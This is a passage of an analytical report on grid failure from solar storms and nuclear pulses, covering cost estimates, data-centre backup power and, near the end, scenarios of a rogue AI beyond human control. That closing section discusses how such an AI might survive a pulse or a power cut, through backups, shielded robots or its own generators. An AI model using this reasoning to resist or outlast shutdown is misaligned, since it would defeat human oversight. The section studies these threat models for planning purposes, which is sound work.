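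The longest estimate comes from the National Research Council workshop of May 2008. Kappenman, then at the consultancy Metatech, described a storm in which the magnetic field changes by 4,800 nanotesla per minute, about ten times the rate in March 1989 and similar to rates reached in the great storm of 1921. Metatech calculated that such a storm could black out areas with more than 130 million people and put about 365 large transformers at risk.

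The workshop report then lists costs of $4 billion to $10 billion for the blackout of August 2003, $81 billion to $125 billion for Hurricane Katrina, and $1 trillion to $2 trillion for the first year after a severe solar storm. The list ends with "Depending on damage, full recovery could take 4 to 10 years" and gives no calculation for this estimate. The same passage describes permanent damage, and how it would slow restoration, as the least understood part of the threat.

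The workshop report's own summary omits this qualification and refers to a scenario "with recovery times of 4 to 10 years". Oak Ridge National Laboratory repeated the figure in a study for three US government agencies, citing the workshop report. Kappenman also wrote or co-wrote three of the technical reports in that study, so the two documents should count as one estimate. *Geomagnetic Storms* (2014), a brief review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, reports that the Department of Homeland Security had noticed that Kappenman was the only source of the more extreme damage estimates.

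Replacing the transformers would take four to ten years only if losses were very heavy and very little help came from abroad. If all 365 failed and each replacement took six months to build, factories would have to complete about nine a month to finish within four years. At three a month, the work would take more than ten years. Rates that low are conceivable if the United States had to rely on its own few factories. With imports, 15 a month would be enough to finish in about two and a half years.

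The estimated first-year cost of $1 trillion to $2 trillion suggests that most of the 130 million people would get their power back much sooner than a year. If losses rose in proportion to population from C-SWIM's $1.81 billion a day for 5.1 million people, a blackout of 130 million people would cost about $46 billion a day and reach that total in three to six weeks. The comparison is crude because the studies used different methods.

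GAO lists four studies that question predictions of long-term damage, including one by EPRI and one by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. In 2011, JASON was not convinced that Kappenman's worst case was plausible, and it objected that the analysis relied on proprietary algorithms. The government marked another of the four, a review of the Metatech reports by Sandia National Laboratories, for official use only.

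### A year without power, and nine deaths in ten

The EMP Commission's 2008 report warned that if large parts of the grid failed for a long time, many people might die because cities could no longer supply the basics of life. In testimony to Congress in October 2017, the commission's former chairman, William Graham, and its chief of staff, Peter Pry, wrote that a year-long nationwide blackout could kill up to nine in ten Americans through starvation, disease and the collapse of society.

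The 90% figure goes back to a congressional hearing in July 2008. Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described an unpublished novel in which most Americans die within a year of a nuclear pulse, and asked whether that was realistic. Graham thought the proportion was in the correct range. He reasoned that a basically rural economy without modern infrastructure could support about 30 million people, a tenth of the population at the time.

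This is a rough estimate of how many people the land could feed without electricity, not the result of a blackout model. It assumes that the whole country has no power for the whole year, that nobody repairs enough of the grid to pump water or mill grain, and that little food or fuel arrives from abroad. EPRI's simulations produced regional collapses but no national one. However, the comparison with the nineteenth century could also be too optimistic about a year-long national collapse, because most people now lack the draught animals, hand tools and farming skills that Americans had then.

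Puerto Rico gives some idea of the effects of a very long outage when help can arrive. Hurricane Maria destroyed much of the island's grid in September 2017, and the last customers waited about 11 months for power. A George Washington University study for the island's government estimated 2,975 excess deaths in the first six months, or about 0.09% of the population. The lack of electricity did not cause all of these deaths. Ships and aircraft brought in food, fuel, generators and repair crews from the mainland, and many people left. A national blackout would cut off much of that help, so the death rate would be higher, but nobody has a sound basis for estimating how much higher.

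The Commission's claims about what would fail are better supported. Water pumps, refrigeration and fuel deliveries would stop within hours or days in places without backup power, so even a two-week blackout of a large city would be dangerous.

### What happened when grids lost power or transformers

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 is the best recent test of recovery from a collapse that leaves the equipment intact. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found that rising voltage set off a cascade of disconnections, which shut down the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal at 12:33. Spain restored its grid using its hydroelectric stations and connections to France and Morocco. Portugal started a hydroelectric station and a gas-fired one, and later reconnected to Spain. Portugal's transmission grid was working again after about 12 hours and Spain's after about 15 and a half.

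This supports NERC's estimate of hours to days after a voltage collapse. Conditions were also favourable, with mild spring weather and power still on in neighbouring grids. A great solar storm could weaken those grids at the same time, and a nuclear E1 pulse could damage the relays and communications that the restart depended on.

In March 2025, a transformer fire at North Hyde, a substation in west London, put the whole site out of service. Around 70,000 customers lost power, but most had it back within hours because the local network company reconnected them through other substations. The National Energy System Operator, which runs Britain's grid, traced the fire to a failed bushing that moisture had probably entered. Tests in 2018 had shown a warning sign that the owner did not deal with.

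Heathrow Airport closed for most of the next day, although two of its three grid connections still worked. Its internal network could not move the critical systems to those connections quickly, so staff had to reconfigure it by hand. How long a large customer goes without power can therefore depend as much on its own wiring as on the public grid.

In April 2013, gunfire damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California, and repairs took 27 days. Operators avoided a widespread blackout by rerouting power around the site and asking power stations in Silicon Valley to produce more. But the attack came at night in mild weather, when the grid had plenty of spare capacity. The transformers could also be repaired, whereas one with burnt windings may need replacing.

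Ukraine has lost transformers on a scale closer to Kappenman's scenario. Russia began sustained attacks on the Ukrainian grid in October 2022. By spring, it had damaged or destroyed more than 40 of the 94 most important high-voltage transformers in government-held territory, according to a 2023 assessment by the United Nations Development Programme and the World Bank. At times, about 12 million people had little or no electricity.

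The grid still kept working for most of that winter. A strike on 23 November 2022 cut off all four nuclear power stations, and operators had reconnected them by 25 November. Utilities then rationed power through scheduled cuts while crews repaired or bypassed damaged substations. Ukraine resumed electricity exports in April 2023, six months after the campaign began.

That is strong evidence that a country can lose nearly half of its most important transformers without a year-long blackout. But Ukraine had advantages another country might lack. Soviet planners had built its grid for much heavier industrial demand, the war had cut consumption by about a third, and other countries sent equipment and electricity. The strikes also came over several months, so crews could repair some damage between attacks, whereas a storm could destroy many transformers in a day. Later Russian attacks brought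 back long power cuts, partly because they destroyed power stations, which spare transformers can't replace.

### Why a day's loss times 365 is too high

Many headline cost estimates come from multiplying a daily loss by the time needed to replace a transformer. The Virginia version of C-SWIM shows how much this method can exaggerate the cost. Verma and colleagues estimate a loss of $230.6 million a day in a 250-year storm. In a separate calculation of the benefits of islanding, they consider replacement times of 180, 365 and 730 days. Multiplying the daily loss by these times gives $41.5 billion, $84.2 billion and $168.3 billion.

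These totals assume that everyone who loses power waits for a new transformer, but operators could reconnect many people through other substations, install spares or ration the remaining power. At Metcalf and North Hyde, operators rerouted power within hours.

The table compares the simple totals with two other recovery patterns. In the first, power returns at a steady rate over the whole period, which halves the total. In the second, a made-up example, rerouting ends 80% of the loss after 3 days, spares end another 15% after 30 days, and the remaining 5% lasts until factories deliver replacements.

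| Replacement time | Everyone waits | Steady recovery | Rerouting and spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | $41.5 billion | $20.8 billion | $3.7 billion |
| 365 days | $84.2 billion | $42.1 billion | $5.8 billion |
| 730 days | $168.3 billion | $84.2 billion | $10.0 billion |

If new transformers take 365 days, rerouting and spares cut the total cost by more than nine-tenths. The 5% who wait for new transformers account for nearly three-quarters of the remaining cost. If that group were 20% and the 3-day group 65%, the cost would rise from $5.8 billion to $18.3 billion.

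Other errors make the estimates too low. The daily figure leaves out voltage collapse, which could cut off far more people for a day or two, and the current average wait for a new transformer is longer than any of the three replacement times. The cost of each day may also change during a long outage, because some businesses would move or buy generators, while others would run out of money and close for good.

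## How data centres cope when the grid fails

Most data centres have their own batteries, generators and fuel, so they can keep running through a blackout like the one in Spain and Portugal in 2025. Few could run for weeks without diesel deliveries, and at least one of the newest AI sites has no backup power for its main computers.

### From batteries to diesel

A server can run for only a few hundredths of a second without power. Data centres therefore use an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which switches to stored energy as soon as the grid voltage drops. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes the common designs. Some sites have large battery units of 2 to 5 megawatts, each supplying a section of the building, while others put a unit of 3 or 4 kilowatts in every rack. Rotary systems store energy in a spinning flywheel, which keeps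 a generator turning while a diesel engine starts.

A data centre's batteries usually last a few minutes, long enough for the diesel generators to start and take over. The generators also power the cooling. Nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, so a hall can overheat while its servers still have battery power.

Data centres keep more generators than they need because some won't start. Suppose a site needs 10 and has 12, and each has a 2% chance of failing independently. The chance that three or more fail, leaving the site short, is about 0.15%. But contaminated fuel or a fault in shared controls could stop several at once. In an outage lasting weeks, engines built for occasional use also need oil changes and repairs.

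### How long the fuel lasts

Most data centres store enough fuel for at least 12 hours at full load, and more cautious operators keep several days' worth, according to *Why didn’t data center operators notice the 2024 solar storms?* (Davis, 2024), by an analyst at the Uptime Institute, a company that certifies data centres. Most sites run below full load, so their fuel lasts longer.

A 20-megawatt site burns about 65,000 litres of diesel in 12 hours at full load, assuming 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour. At 40% load, the same fuel lasts about 30 hours. It would run out slightly sooner in practice because engines are less efficient at low load, although staff can reduce this loss by switching some engines off and running the rest harder. The table applies the same calculation to larger fuel stores.

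| Fuel store at full load | Time at 70% load | Time at 40% load |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 17 hours | 30 hours |
| 2 days | 2.9 days | 5 days |
| 4 days | 5.7 days | 10 days |

After the 2025 blackout, Spain's transmission grid took about 15 and a half hours to recover. A data centre with the smallest fuel store would have run out before then at full load, but at 40% load it would have had about half its fuel left. It could have made the fuel last longer by switching off less important computers. Davis says that few operators have a plan for this yet, but that it can add substantial running time.

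### What the 2024 storms tested

After a major solar storm, the Uptime Institute interviews data-centre operators and checks press reports for effects on data centres and grids. It found no evidence of disruption from the storms of May and October 2024. Davis credits grid operators' preparations, the data centres' own backup power and "a dose of good luck".

The finding supports the view that severe but not extreme storms don't harm computers directly. It is weak evidence of how data centres would cope with an extreme storm, because the grid stayed up in 2024 and backup power was barely needed.

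A storm could cause trouble for a data centre even without a blackout. Saturated transformers add harmonics to the grid's supply, and a UPS can filter only a limited amount of this distortion. If power quality gets bad enough, the site switches to its generators and starts using up its fuel while the grid is still running.

### Why a regional blackout breaks the refuelling plan

Operators usually contract with suppliers to deliver diesel during an outage. This works well when one site loses power, because the supplier has plenty of trucks and its depot is still running. In a regional blackout, every data centre needs fuel at once, and so do hospitals, water companies and telephone networks. Davis warns that demand could empty local storage tanks, there may be too few tankers, and fuel depots may lose power.

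Dominion Energy supplies about 4,000 megawatts to data centres in Northern Virginia, according to *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the American Security Project, a Washington think tank. Generating that much power from diesel would take about 26 million litres a day, or roughly 760 large road tanker loads. Fuel stored on site would last a day or more, but many sites would then need deliveries at about the same time.

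A contract with a second diesel supplier helps only if that supplier uses a different depot, preferably outside the blackout area. Even then, a government might send the fuel to hospitals first. An operator can rely on the diesel already in its tanks, so the amount it stores matters more than the terms of its supply contracts.

### When data centres leave the grid together

Data centres can also switch to backup power while the grid is still working. In July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to put the line back into service, which caused six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, but the local voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

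The data centres' own controls moved about 1,500 megawatts of demand to backup power. The utility's relays worked correctly and didn't disconnect any data centres. NERC traced most of the loss to a setting that counts voltage dips. Typically, a site that detects three dips within a minute disconnects from the grid and stays on backup power until staff reconnect it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that moment and didn't return for hours.

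The sudden drop in demand raised the local voltage to 7% above normal, and operators had to disconnect capacitors to bring it down. The grid was never in danger, but NERC warned that the risk would grow with the number of data centres.

Two years later, on 22 July 2026, a much larger group of data centres left the grid after a mechanical failure took another 230-kilovolt line out of service in northern Virginia. Data centres using 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power, which pushed the voltage up, and the high voltage made others using 1,099 megawatts leave too. Demand across the region fell by about 3,800 megawatts. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., needed nine minutes to bring supply and demand back within its limits. It was the largest such event PJM had experienced. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, attributes it to the way data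 centres respond to brief changes in voltage.

These events also tested backup power on a larger scale than anyone would attempt on purpose. The results were encouraging, although NERC and PJM were investigating the grid and didn't count the generators that failed to start.

A solar storm could set off the same behaviour. Each time a capacitor bank or line trips, the voltage changes, and a few such events close together could make many data centres switch to their generators. If they left gradually, this might help a strained grid, because lower demand reduces the load on hot transformers and helps to hold up a sagging voltage. But if thousands of megawatts of demand disappeared within seconds, the voltage could overshoot, and rising voltage set off the Iberian collapse.

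Regulators are working on rules to keep data centres connected to the grid through brief faults. In July 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit a first set of mandatory standards for data centres by the end of the year. PJM expects the requirements for staying connected through voltage changes to follow in 2027. Such rules would also save diesel, because sites would no longer burn it for hours after a fault that lasted a fraction of a second.

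NERC says operators need agreements on how fast large users may reconnect, because a sudden rise in demand is as hard to manage as a sudden fall. Data centres would therefore probably be among the last users to be reconnected after a total blackout. A 300-megawatt campus would overwhelm a newly restarted grid of 200 megawatts, and operators would have little reason to hurry if the campus's own generators were still running.

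### The order of October 2026

On 12 October 2026, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, issued an emergency order that let the grid operator PJM move data centres to backup power from 13 to 16 October. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026), PJM could direct backup generators to run as a last resort before or during an Energy Emergency Alert 3, the level at which a grid operator may have to cut customers off. Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, reports that the order allowed PJM to switch "large-load customers" to their own supplies.

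Owners of power stations and lines shut them down for maintenance in mild weather, when demand is usually low. Data centres make this harder because they need about as much power in October as in July, according to PJM's head of system operations (Souder, 2026, *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality*).

The Department of Energy issued similar orders during a January cold spell and a summer heat wave. PJM nearly had to use the summer order on the evening of 2 July, according to the department's *Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), which extended it. The extended order exempts hospitals, emergency call centres, waterworks and gas pipeline facilities, among others.

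The department estimates that the country has more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation. Most of it can't feed the grid, because data centres generally power only themselves (Fortune, *Over a million people are losing power during a freezing snowstorm*, 2026). But when they run on their own generators, they draw less from the grid, which leaves more power for everyone else.

Similar orders could help in a solar storm by letting operators reduce the load on transformers before they overheat. They would have to be issued quickly, because the fastest solar clouds reach the Earth in 15 to 18 hours. The October order came a day after PJM applied, though the department granted the July extension on the day PJM asked. A standing order that took effect with a severe storm warning would be safer than relying on a same-day decision.

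An order to run backup generators to help the grid uses up fuel that data centres may need later. A site with 30 hours of diesel that uses 12 of them this way has 18 left if the grid fails anyway. Operators would want to refill their tanks while fuel depots still had power.

### Campuses too big for diesel

Diesel backup becomes impractical at the size of the largest AI sites. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* gives the power demand of the computing equipment at one Microsoft site as 321 megawatts. Running that equipment on diesel would take about 2.1 million litres a day, or about 60 tanker loads, not including fuel for cooling. The equipment would also need 65 to 160 of the large UPS units that NERC describes.

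Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the company picked Atlanta for a data centre because grid power there is reliable, so it could do without on-site generation and uninterruptible power supplies for the GPUs, the chips that do most of the AI work. It says the site can be available 99.99% of the time for the price of 99.9% availability. The 99.99% figure allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year, so a nine-hour blackout like Québec's would use up about ten years' allowance.

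The decision to leave GPUs without backup power makes sense against ordinary risks, because a good transmission connection rarely fails. But a severe solar storm can black out even a well-run grid, so past reliability is a poor guide to that risk. The GPUs would then stop at once and stay off until the grid returned.

### Gas turbines on the site

A site that makes all its own power from gas and has no link to the grid is at little risk from geomagnetically induced current, because its cables are too short to pick up much voltage. Its weak points are instead the long pipeline that delivers the gas and the companies that supply it.

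A 500-megawatt plant that is 38% efficient burns about 3 million cubic metres of gas a day. Storing even a few days' supply on site would require very large tanks or equipment to liquefy the gas, so most sites will depend on continuous delivery. Pipelines hold some gas in reserve, so pressure may take hours to fall after their electric compressors stop, but a long regional blackout could still shut down the turbines.

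The July order's exemption for gas facilities suggests that officials want to keep those facilities' backup generators in reserve. That is reassuring for an AI campus, though a gas shortage would raise the question of whether homes and public power stations should get gas first. Turbines that can also burn diesel would give a site some protection until its diesel ran out.

A site without a grid connection also has to handle its own failures. If one turbine trips, the others must pick up its load immediately, or the whole site may lose power and need its own black-start generator to restart. AI training makes this harder because the demand from thousands of chips working in step can rise and fall sharply. Large batteries can smooth out these swings, but they can't replace a turbine for long.

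### The campus's own transformers

A campus that uses the grid also depends on its own substation. If some of the substation's transformers survive, the campus can keep running at a lower load, but if all of them fail, backup generators can't power it through a wait of more than two years for replacements.

Owners can reduce the risk from solar storms when they design the substation, by choosing transformers with delta high-voltage windings or adding blocking devices to earthed ones. They could also disconnect the transformers before a storm and run on generators.

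The smaller transformers that step the voltage down inside the campus are less of a concern, because they are easier to replace and receive hardly any induced current. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* estimates that a 100-megawatt AI site needs 150 to 200 tons of transformer steel. That is more than the core of a single large power transformer contains, so much of it must be in these smaller units.

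### Training can pause

Training a large AI model takes weeks or months, but it doesn't have to be continuous. The software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state, and can restart from there. If it saves a checkpoint every hour, a sudden blackout wipes out half an hour of work on average, and restarting takes some additional time. A two-day blackout therefore delays the model by a little over two days.

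In *How Space Weather Could Bust The AI Boom*, an opinion piece for SpaceNews, Scott McIntosh, a former deputy director of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, writes that data centres can't tolerate brief outages, which may corrupt work, damage hardware or destroy data. This is a fair description of a bank's data centre, or of an AI site that keeps its only checkpoints on the machines that lose power. But Microsoft probably wouldn't have left the GPUs in Atlanta without backup if a brief outage did serious harm there. McIntosh has a stronger argument that batteries and generators can't carry data centres through a prolonged blackout.

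Newer designs spread a single training job over several sites. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes such a network. If the chips must work in step, a blackout in Georgia could also halt the work in Wisconsin, but engineers could then restart the job on the sites that still had power. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* counts resilience among the benefits of moving work between sites. That benefit depends on whether the software can cope with losing a whole site and whether a recent checkpoint is stored at another site.

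### Serving users can't wait

Users of an AI model expect an answer within seconds, so the company running it has to send their requests to a region that still has power. It can do this quickly if that region already has copies of the model and enough spare chips.

Suppose a company serves its users from five equal regions, each running at 80% of capacity. If one fails, the other four can just absorb its work by running at 100%. If all five had been running at 90%, the remaining four could handle only about 89% of requests, and the company would have to turn some users away, give shorter answers or switch to a smaller model.

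The American Security Project says that demand for AI computing exceeds supply and that only about 1% of data-centre space is available. But a company that trains models as well as running them can free up capacity that those figures don't count, by pausing training in a region with power and using the chips to answer requests. Delaying training by a week does much less immediate harm than a hospital or power company losing a system it relies on.

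Having enough chips elsewhere doesn't guarantee that services can move there smoothly. In October 2025, a software fault at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted banking, logistics and government services, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. Amazon had many other regions, but some customers had built their services around that one. The institute wants the government to encourage companies to spread data centres across regions, which would protect well against a regional blackout but less well against a solar storm that hit several regions on the same day.

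### Protecting data centres from E1

Backup power is of little use if the equipment that controls it has failed. E1, the fast first phase of a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, could damage generator controls, cooling systems and network equipment as well as servers, because copper power and control cables run to all of them.

The tests described earlier involved relays and substation buildings, so they are only a rough guide to server halls. Metal racks and server cases give some shielding, but they have openings for air and cables. Even in the shielded control buildings that Schweitzer tested, the shielding was much weaker at doors and vents. A data centre has many such openings because it must remove so much heat.

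Sverdlik (2016), in *Can Space Weather Kill the Cloud?*, reports that Rich Banta, co-founder of the American company Lifeline Data Centers, stopped a project just before construction began and had it redesigned for protection. The new plan enclosed the building, backup generators and cooling equipment in metal, and fitted the incoming power lines with filters that could stop a very fast surge. The redesign raised the project's cost by about 60% and added about 12 months. Banta thinks it is nearly impossible to protect an existing data centre in this way. Lifeline sells protected space, so it has an interest in that view, but sealing every opening in a working building would clearly be difficult.

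### Who should pay for it

Annie Chestnut Tutor and Wilson Beaver of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, want Congress to require protection against electromagnetic pulses and solar storms. In *Congress Should Stop Researching Data Center Threats and Start Protecting Them* (2025), they propose adding both threats to a law on minimum standards for data centres. They also suggest that Congress consider paying to protect existing sites, although they admit this would be harder to win support for.

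Their best argument is that most data centres appear to have no such protection and that adding it during construction is much easier than adding it later. But they also write that a solar storm or a pulse would "wipe out all electronics" in its path. This is wrong for solar storms, which don't produce anything like E1, and it goes well beyond the evidence on nuclear pulses. The law they want to amend deals with federal agencies' data centres, so it might not apply to a private AI campus.

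The American Security Project wants the government to recognise AI data centres as a critical infrastructure sector and set basic standards for their physical and cyber security. It lists power disruptions, physical attacks and cyberattacks among the most serious threats, but its recommendations don't cover electromagnetic pulses. It estimates that cyber and physical defences will need an extra $2 billion by 2030.

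Shielding could easily cost more than that at a single site. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Atlanta site cost $12.2 billion. If a third of that paid for the buildings, power and cooling, and shielding added 60% to that third, shielding would cost about $2.4 billion, a fifth of the site's total cost. Even if a pulse would destroy everything at an unshielded site, the owner would break even only if the chance of such a pulse during the site's life were about 20%. The chips would also be outdated within a few years, which weakens the case for shielding. A year's delay might cost an AI company even more than the shielding.

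Some sceptics add that a hostile country could disrupt infrastructure more easily with a cyberattack. That is a reason to fund cyber security first, because cyberattacks happen every day, but it doesn't rule out a nuclear pulse in a major war.

The owner's calculation leaves out the losses of everyone who depends on the site. Lifeline's customers included federal agencies and medical institutions, for which downtime is extremely expensive. Full shielding may be worth the money for a small number of sites with customers like these. Those sites would also need several weeks of fuel, because a shielded building with 12 hours of diesel would soon lose power too. For an ordinary AI campus, it makes more sense to start with surge filters, protected generator controls and a few spare parts in a shielded store. These cost far less than enclosing a building in metal, and could help the site restart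 once the grid comes back.

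## Grid failure in catastrophic-risk scenarios about AI

Some researchers study a long blackout as a catastrophe that could set civilisation back for generations. Others write about electricity as the weak point of an AI that has escaped human control, of a rival country's AI project, or of a society that has come to rely on AI. Both groups rely mostly on expert judgement, analogies with Cold War strategy and role-playing exercises, which are much weaker evidence than the storm records and equipment tests they sometimes draw on.

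### A world without industry

In *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (2021), Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues consider catastrophes that disable electricity, and industry with it, across a region or the whole world. Possible causes include extreme solar storms, nuclear electromagnetic pulses, coordinated cyberattacks, and pandemics that keep too many people from work. Two of the four authors worked for ALLFED, the non-profit whose researchers later estimated how many transformers a great solar storm would overheat.

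They think such a catastrophe is unlikely to kill everyone directly. But they worry that cities and large-scale cooperation could collapse and never recover, because people have already used up the most accessible fossil fuels, the climate may become less stable, and technical knowledge could be lost. A long collapse would also leave humanity less able to survive a later disaster, such as a supervolcanic eruption.

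One paper puts the cost of protecting grids against solar storms and nuclear pulses at about $20 billion for the United States and $100 billion worldwide. It proposes spending roughly $30 million on ways to cope if protection fails. About $5 million of that would buy 10 large shortwave radio stations and 4,000 small receivers, all with backup power. Even without motor vehicles, 80% of the world's people would then be within a day's journey of a receiver. The rest of the money would pay for government plans and tested instructions on treating water, making farm tools and turning cars into animal-drawn carts.

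They argue that farming without industry could feed everyone, with a yield of about 1.3 tonnes of dry food per hectare a year. A person needs roughly 0.2 tonnes a year, so the world's 1.5 billion hectares of cropland could feed nearly 10 billion people if pests, seed and livestock took none of it. The margin is thin, and the food would have to reach people without lorries. Their outlook is still far more hopeful than that of the EMP Commission's former chairman for a United States without modern infrastructure. Much depends on whether city dwellers could learn to farm by hand before a few months of stored food ran out.

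### Comparing preparation with AI safety

The researchers compared these preparations with AI safety because specialists in existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse, generally consider AI the greatest such threat. They measured the share of humanity's long-term potential that a dollar would save. For a catastrophe that stops nearly all industry, the calculation is roughly:

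Benefit per dollar ≈ yearly chance × years of protection × share of potential lost × share of that loss prevented ÷ cost

They ran it with two sets of inputs. Denkenberger supplied most of one set, with help from a poll at a 2018 conference of effective altruists. Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, supplied the other. Each input was a range, and a computer sampled the ranges up to 32,000 times. The table shows the averages.

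| Input | Denkenberger and poll | Sandberg |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year of near-total loss of industry | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Years of protection | 25 | 20 |
| Long-term potential lost | 16% | 7% |
| Share of that loss prevented | 40% | 3% |
| Cost | $30 million | $50 million |

Multiplying the averages gives a saving of about 0.5% of humanity's potential in the first column and 0.004% in the second, and the difference per dollar is roughly 200-fold. The largest disagreement, which accounts for a factor of 13, is over whether the preparations would work.

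The 40% comes from the conference. After a presentation, audience members estimated how much potential a global loss of industry would destroy now and after $30 million of preparation. They chose from four broad bands, and the model converted each answer to a single number. Half the audience chose the 10% to 100% band, which counted as 30%. The next band, 1% to 10%, counted as 3%, so a person whose second estimate was one band lower was treated as expecting preparation to cut the damage by 90%.

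The next table compares a dollar spent on preparation with a dollar added to $3 billion of AI safety spending. The first figure in each cell is the ratio of average benefits, and the second is the probability, according to the model, that preparation is the better use of money.

| Money spent on preparation | Denkenberger and poll | Sandberg |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar now | 5,000 times; over 99% | 20 times; 99% |
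| Average over the whole programme | 100 times; 95% | 0.2 times; 76% |
| The programme's last dollar | 20 times; 88% | 0.05 times; 50% |

In the middle figures for Sandberg, preparation has a 76% chance of being better than AI safety, but its average benefit is only a fifth as large. This can happen when one option has a small chance of an enormous payoff. Suppose preparation always yields 2, while AI safety has a 90% chance of yielding 1 and a 10% chance of yielding 100. Preparation wins 90% of the time, but AI safety's average is 10.9, more than five times as high. The confidence figures that lead the paper's abstract therefore favor preparation more than the averages do.

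The averages also suggest how much spending is justified. The researchers assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent, which was under $100,000. Sandberg's 20-fold advantage would then disappear once spending reaches about $2 million, and Denkenberger's 5,000-fold advantage at about $500 million. Both sets of inputs support a small first programme, but only Denkenberger's supports the full $30 million.

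### How far to trust the comparison

The paper tests the result for the next dollar by moving inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges. AI safety had the higher average only after seven inputs were changed in Denkenberger's version and four in Sandberg's. This is reassuring only if the ranges are reasonable.

Some of the estimates look doubtful. Denkenberger's inputs give a 3% annual chance of a catastrophe that disables a tenth of world industry, which would make one more likely than not within 25 years. Sandberg's give 0.4% a year, or about 10% over the same period. The researchers knew of no quantitative estimates for several of the causes, including a coordinated cyberattack, and the published estimates for extreme solar storms differed by orders of magnitude.

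Denkenberger's version also assumes that losing a tenth of industry would destroy 13% of humanity's long-term potential, almost as much as the 16% it assumes for losing nearly all industry. The 13% comes from a separate survey about a 10% food shortfall. A smaller catastrophe could lead to nuclear war, but it is hard to see why it would do nearly as much lasting harm as a worldwide collapse.

Since 2021, a global collapse caused by a solar storm has looked less likely. The paper suggests that near-total loss might correspond to rare solar superflares, with a chance of about 0.1% a year. Denkenberger's later study with Rivers and Gajewski found that even a storm ten times rarer would cause long-term power loss for only about 1% of people in Europe and North America. That study had serious weaknesses, but it weakens the case for the higher probabilities. The paper's AI safety inputs also predate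 today's AI systems.

A draft of *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry* states that AI safety is more important overall than preparing for blackouts and deserves more money in total. The paper's argument for preparation is that almost nobody had funded it.

### Would a long blackout make AI more or less dangerous?

A worldwide loss of industry would delay artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well as people can. Denkenberger and colleagues discuss the possibility that a catastrophe leaves people with worse values, which a powerful AI might then make permanent. A long delay could give those values time to fade first. The loss of industry might also slow safety research less than research on making AI more capable, because safety research needs less computing power.

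The paper also gives the opposing argument, which is stronger. Losing industry would drastically reduce humanity's ability to cooperate and to use technology against existential risks. The trauma could also make later catastrophes more likely, including a global totalitarian government. Delaying AGI would do little for safety if the people who eventually built it were poorer, more frightened and less able to cooperate than people today.

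The argument for delay also depends on a worldwide collapse. A regional blackout like the ones EPRI simulated would leave computers running elsewhere, and companies could move much of their AI work there.

### A nuclear pulse against a rogue AI

Denkenberger and colleagues mention in passing that people might deliberately shut down the world's electricity to stop a rogue AI, meaning one outside human control. Vermeer (2025) examined the use of a high-altitude nuclear electromagnetic pulse as a last resort in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND. Vermeer told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" when they discuss such scenarios.

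The paper considers only an extreme case, in which an AI has spread or will probably spread around the world, threatens an imminent catastrophe and can survive without human maintainers. It compares a pulse with shutting down the Internet and with releasing specialised AI programs that would remove the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. The United States might attempt any of the three alone and at short notice.

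Vermeer concludes that a pulse is "a highly unattractive option except in the most extreme circumstances", partly because nobody knows how much it would damage computers. Buildings weaken the pulse, especially the kinds that house large computing facilities, and modern electronics often have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer thinks the effect is probably unknowable without setting off a pulse.

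An electromagnetic pulse used against a hostile AI might damage the grid more than the computers. People would lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight the AI. If the AI had backups, or robots with shielded electronics, it might recover while people were still trying to restore the power. A pulse would make sense only if it reduced the AI's ability to threaten people more than it reduced their ability to respond.

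The other main danger is nuclear war. A pulse would look to other countries like the start of a nuclear attack, and they might retaliate before anyone could convince them otherwise.

The case against using an electromagnetic pulse to shut down AI holds whether the EMP Commission or EPRI is right about transformer damage. The blackout could kill a great many people if the Commission is right, and if EPRI is right, much of the grid could be running again before some data centres ran out of fuel.

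In this scenario, a pulse would badly disrupt an AI that still depended on the public grid and human technicians, but people could also stop such an AI by less destructive means. An AI that could generate its own power and repair its own machines would be harder to stop by those means, but also the most likely to survive the pulse.

When authorities know where a rogue AI is running, Vermeer suggests cutting power to that cluster of data centres or to the region. For the computers to stop, the operators would also have to shut down their backup power. Disconnection from the grid would barely affect sites that generate their own electricity from gas.

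Vermeer calls the analysis preliminary. It draws on published research about electromagnetic pulses, without new tests or simulations, so its value is in its reasoning. Its main conclusion is that no existing technical tool is likely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread around the world, which makes prevention and advance planning much more important.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise simulating a White House meeting about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. They gave priority to faster analysis of such attacks, a detailed response plan, and more resilient critical infrastructure. The exercise shows what people in that position would want, but not whether a sturdier grid would be enough. The participants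 wanted to keep infrastructure working during an attack by a rogue AI, whereas an electromagnetic pulse would disable it.

### Sabotage between rival states

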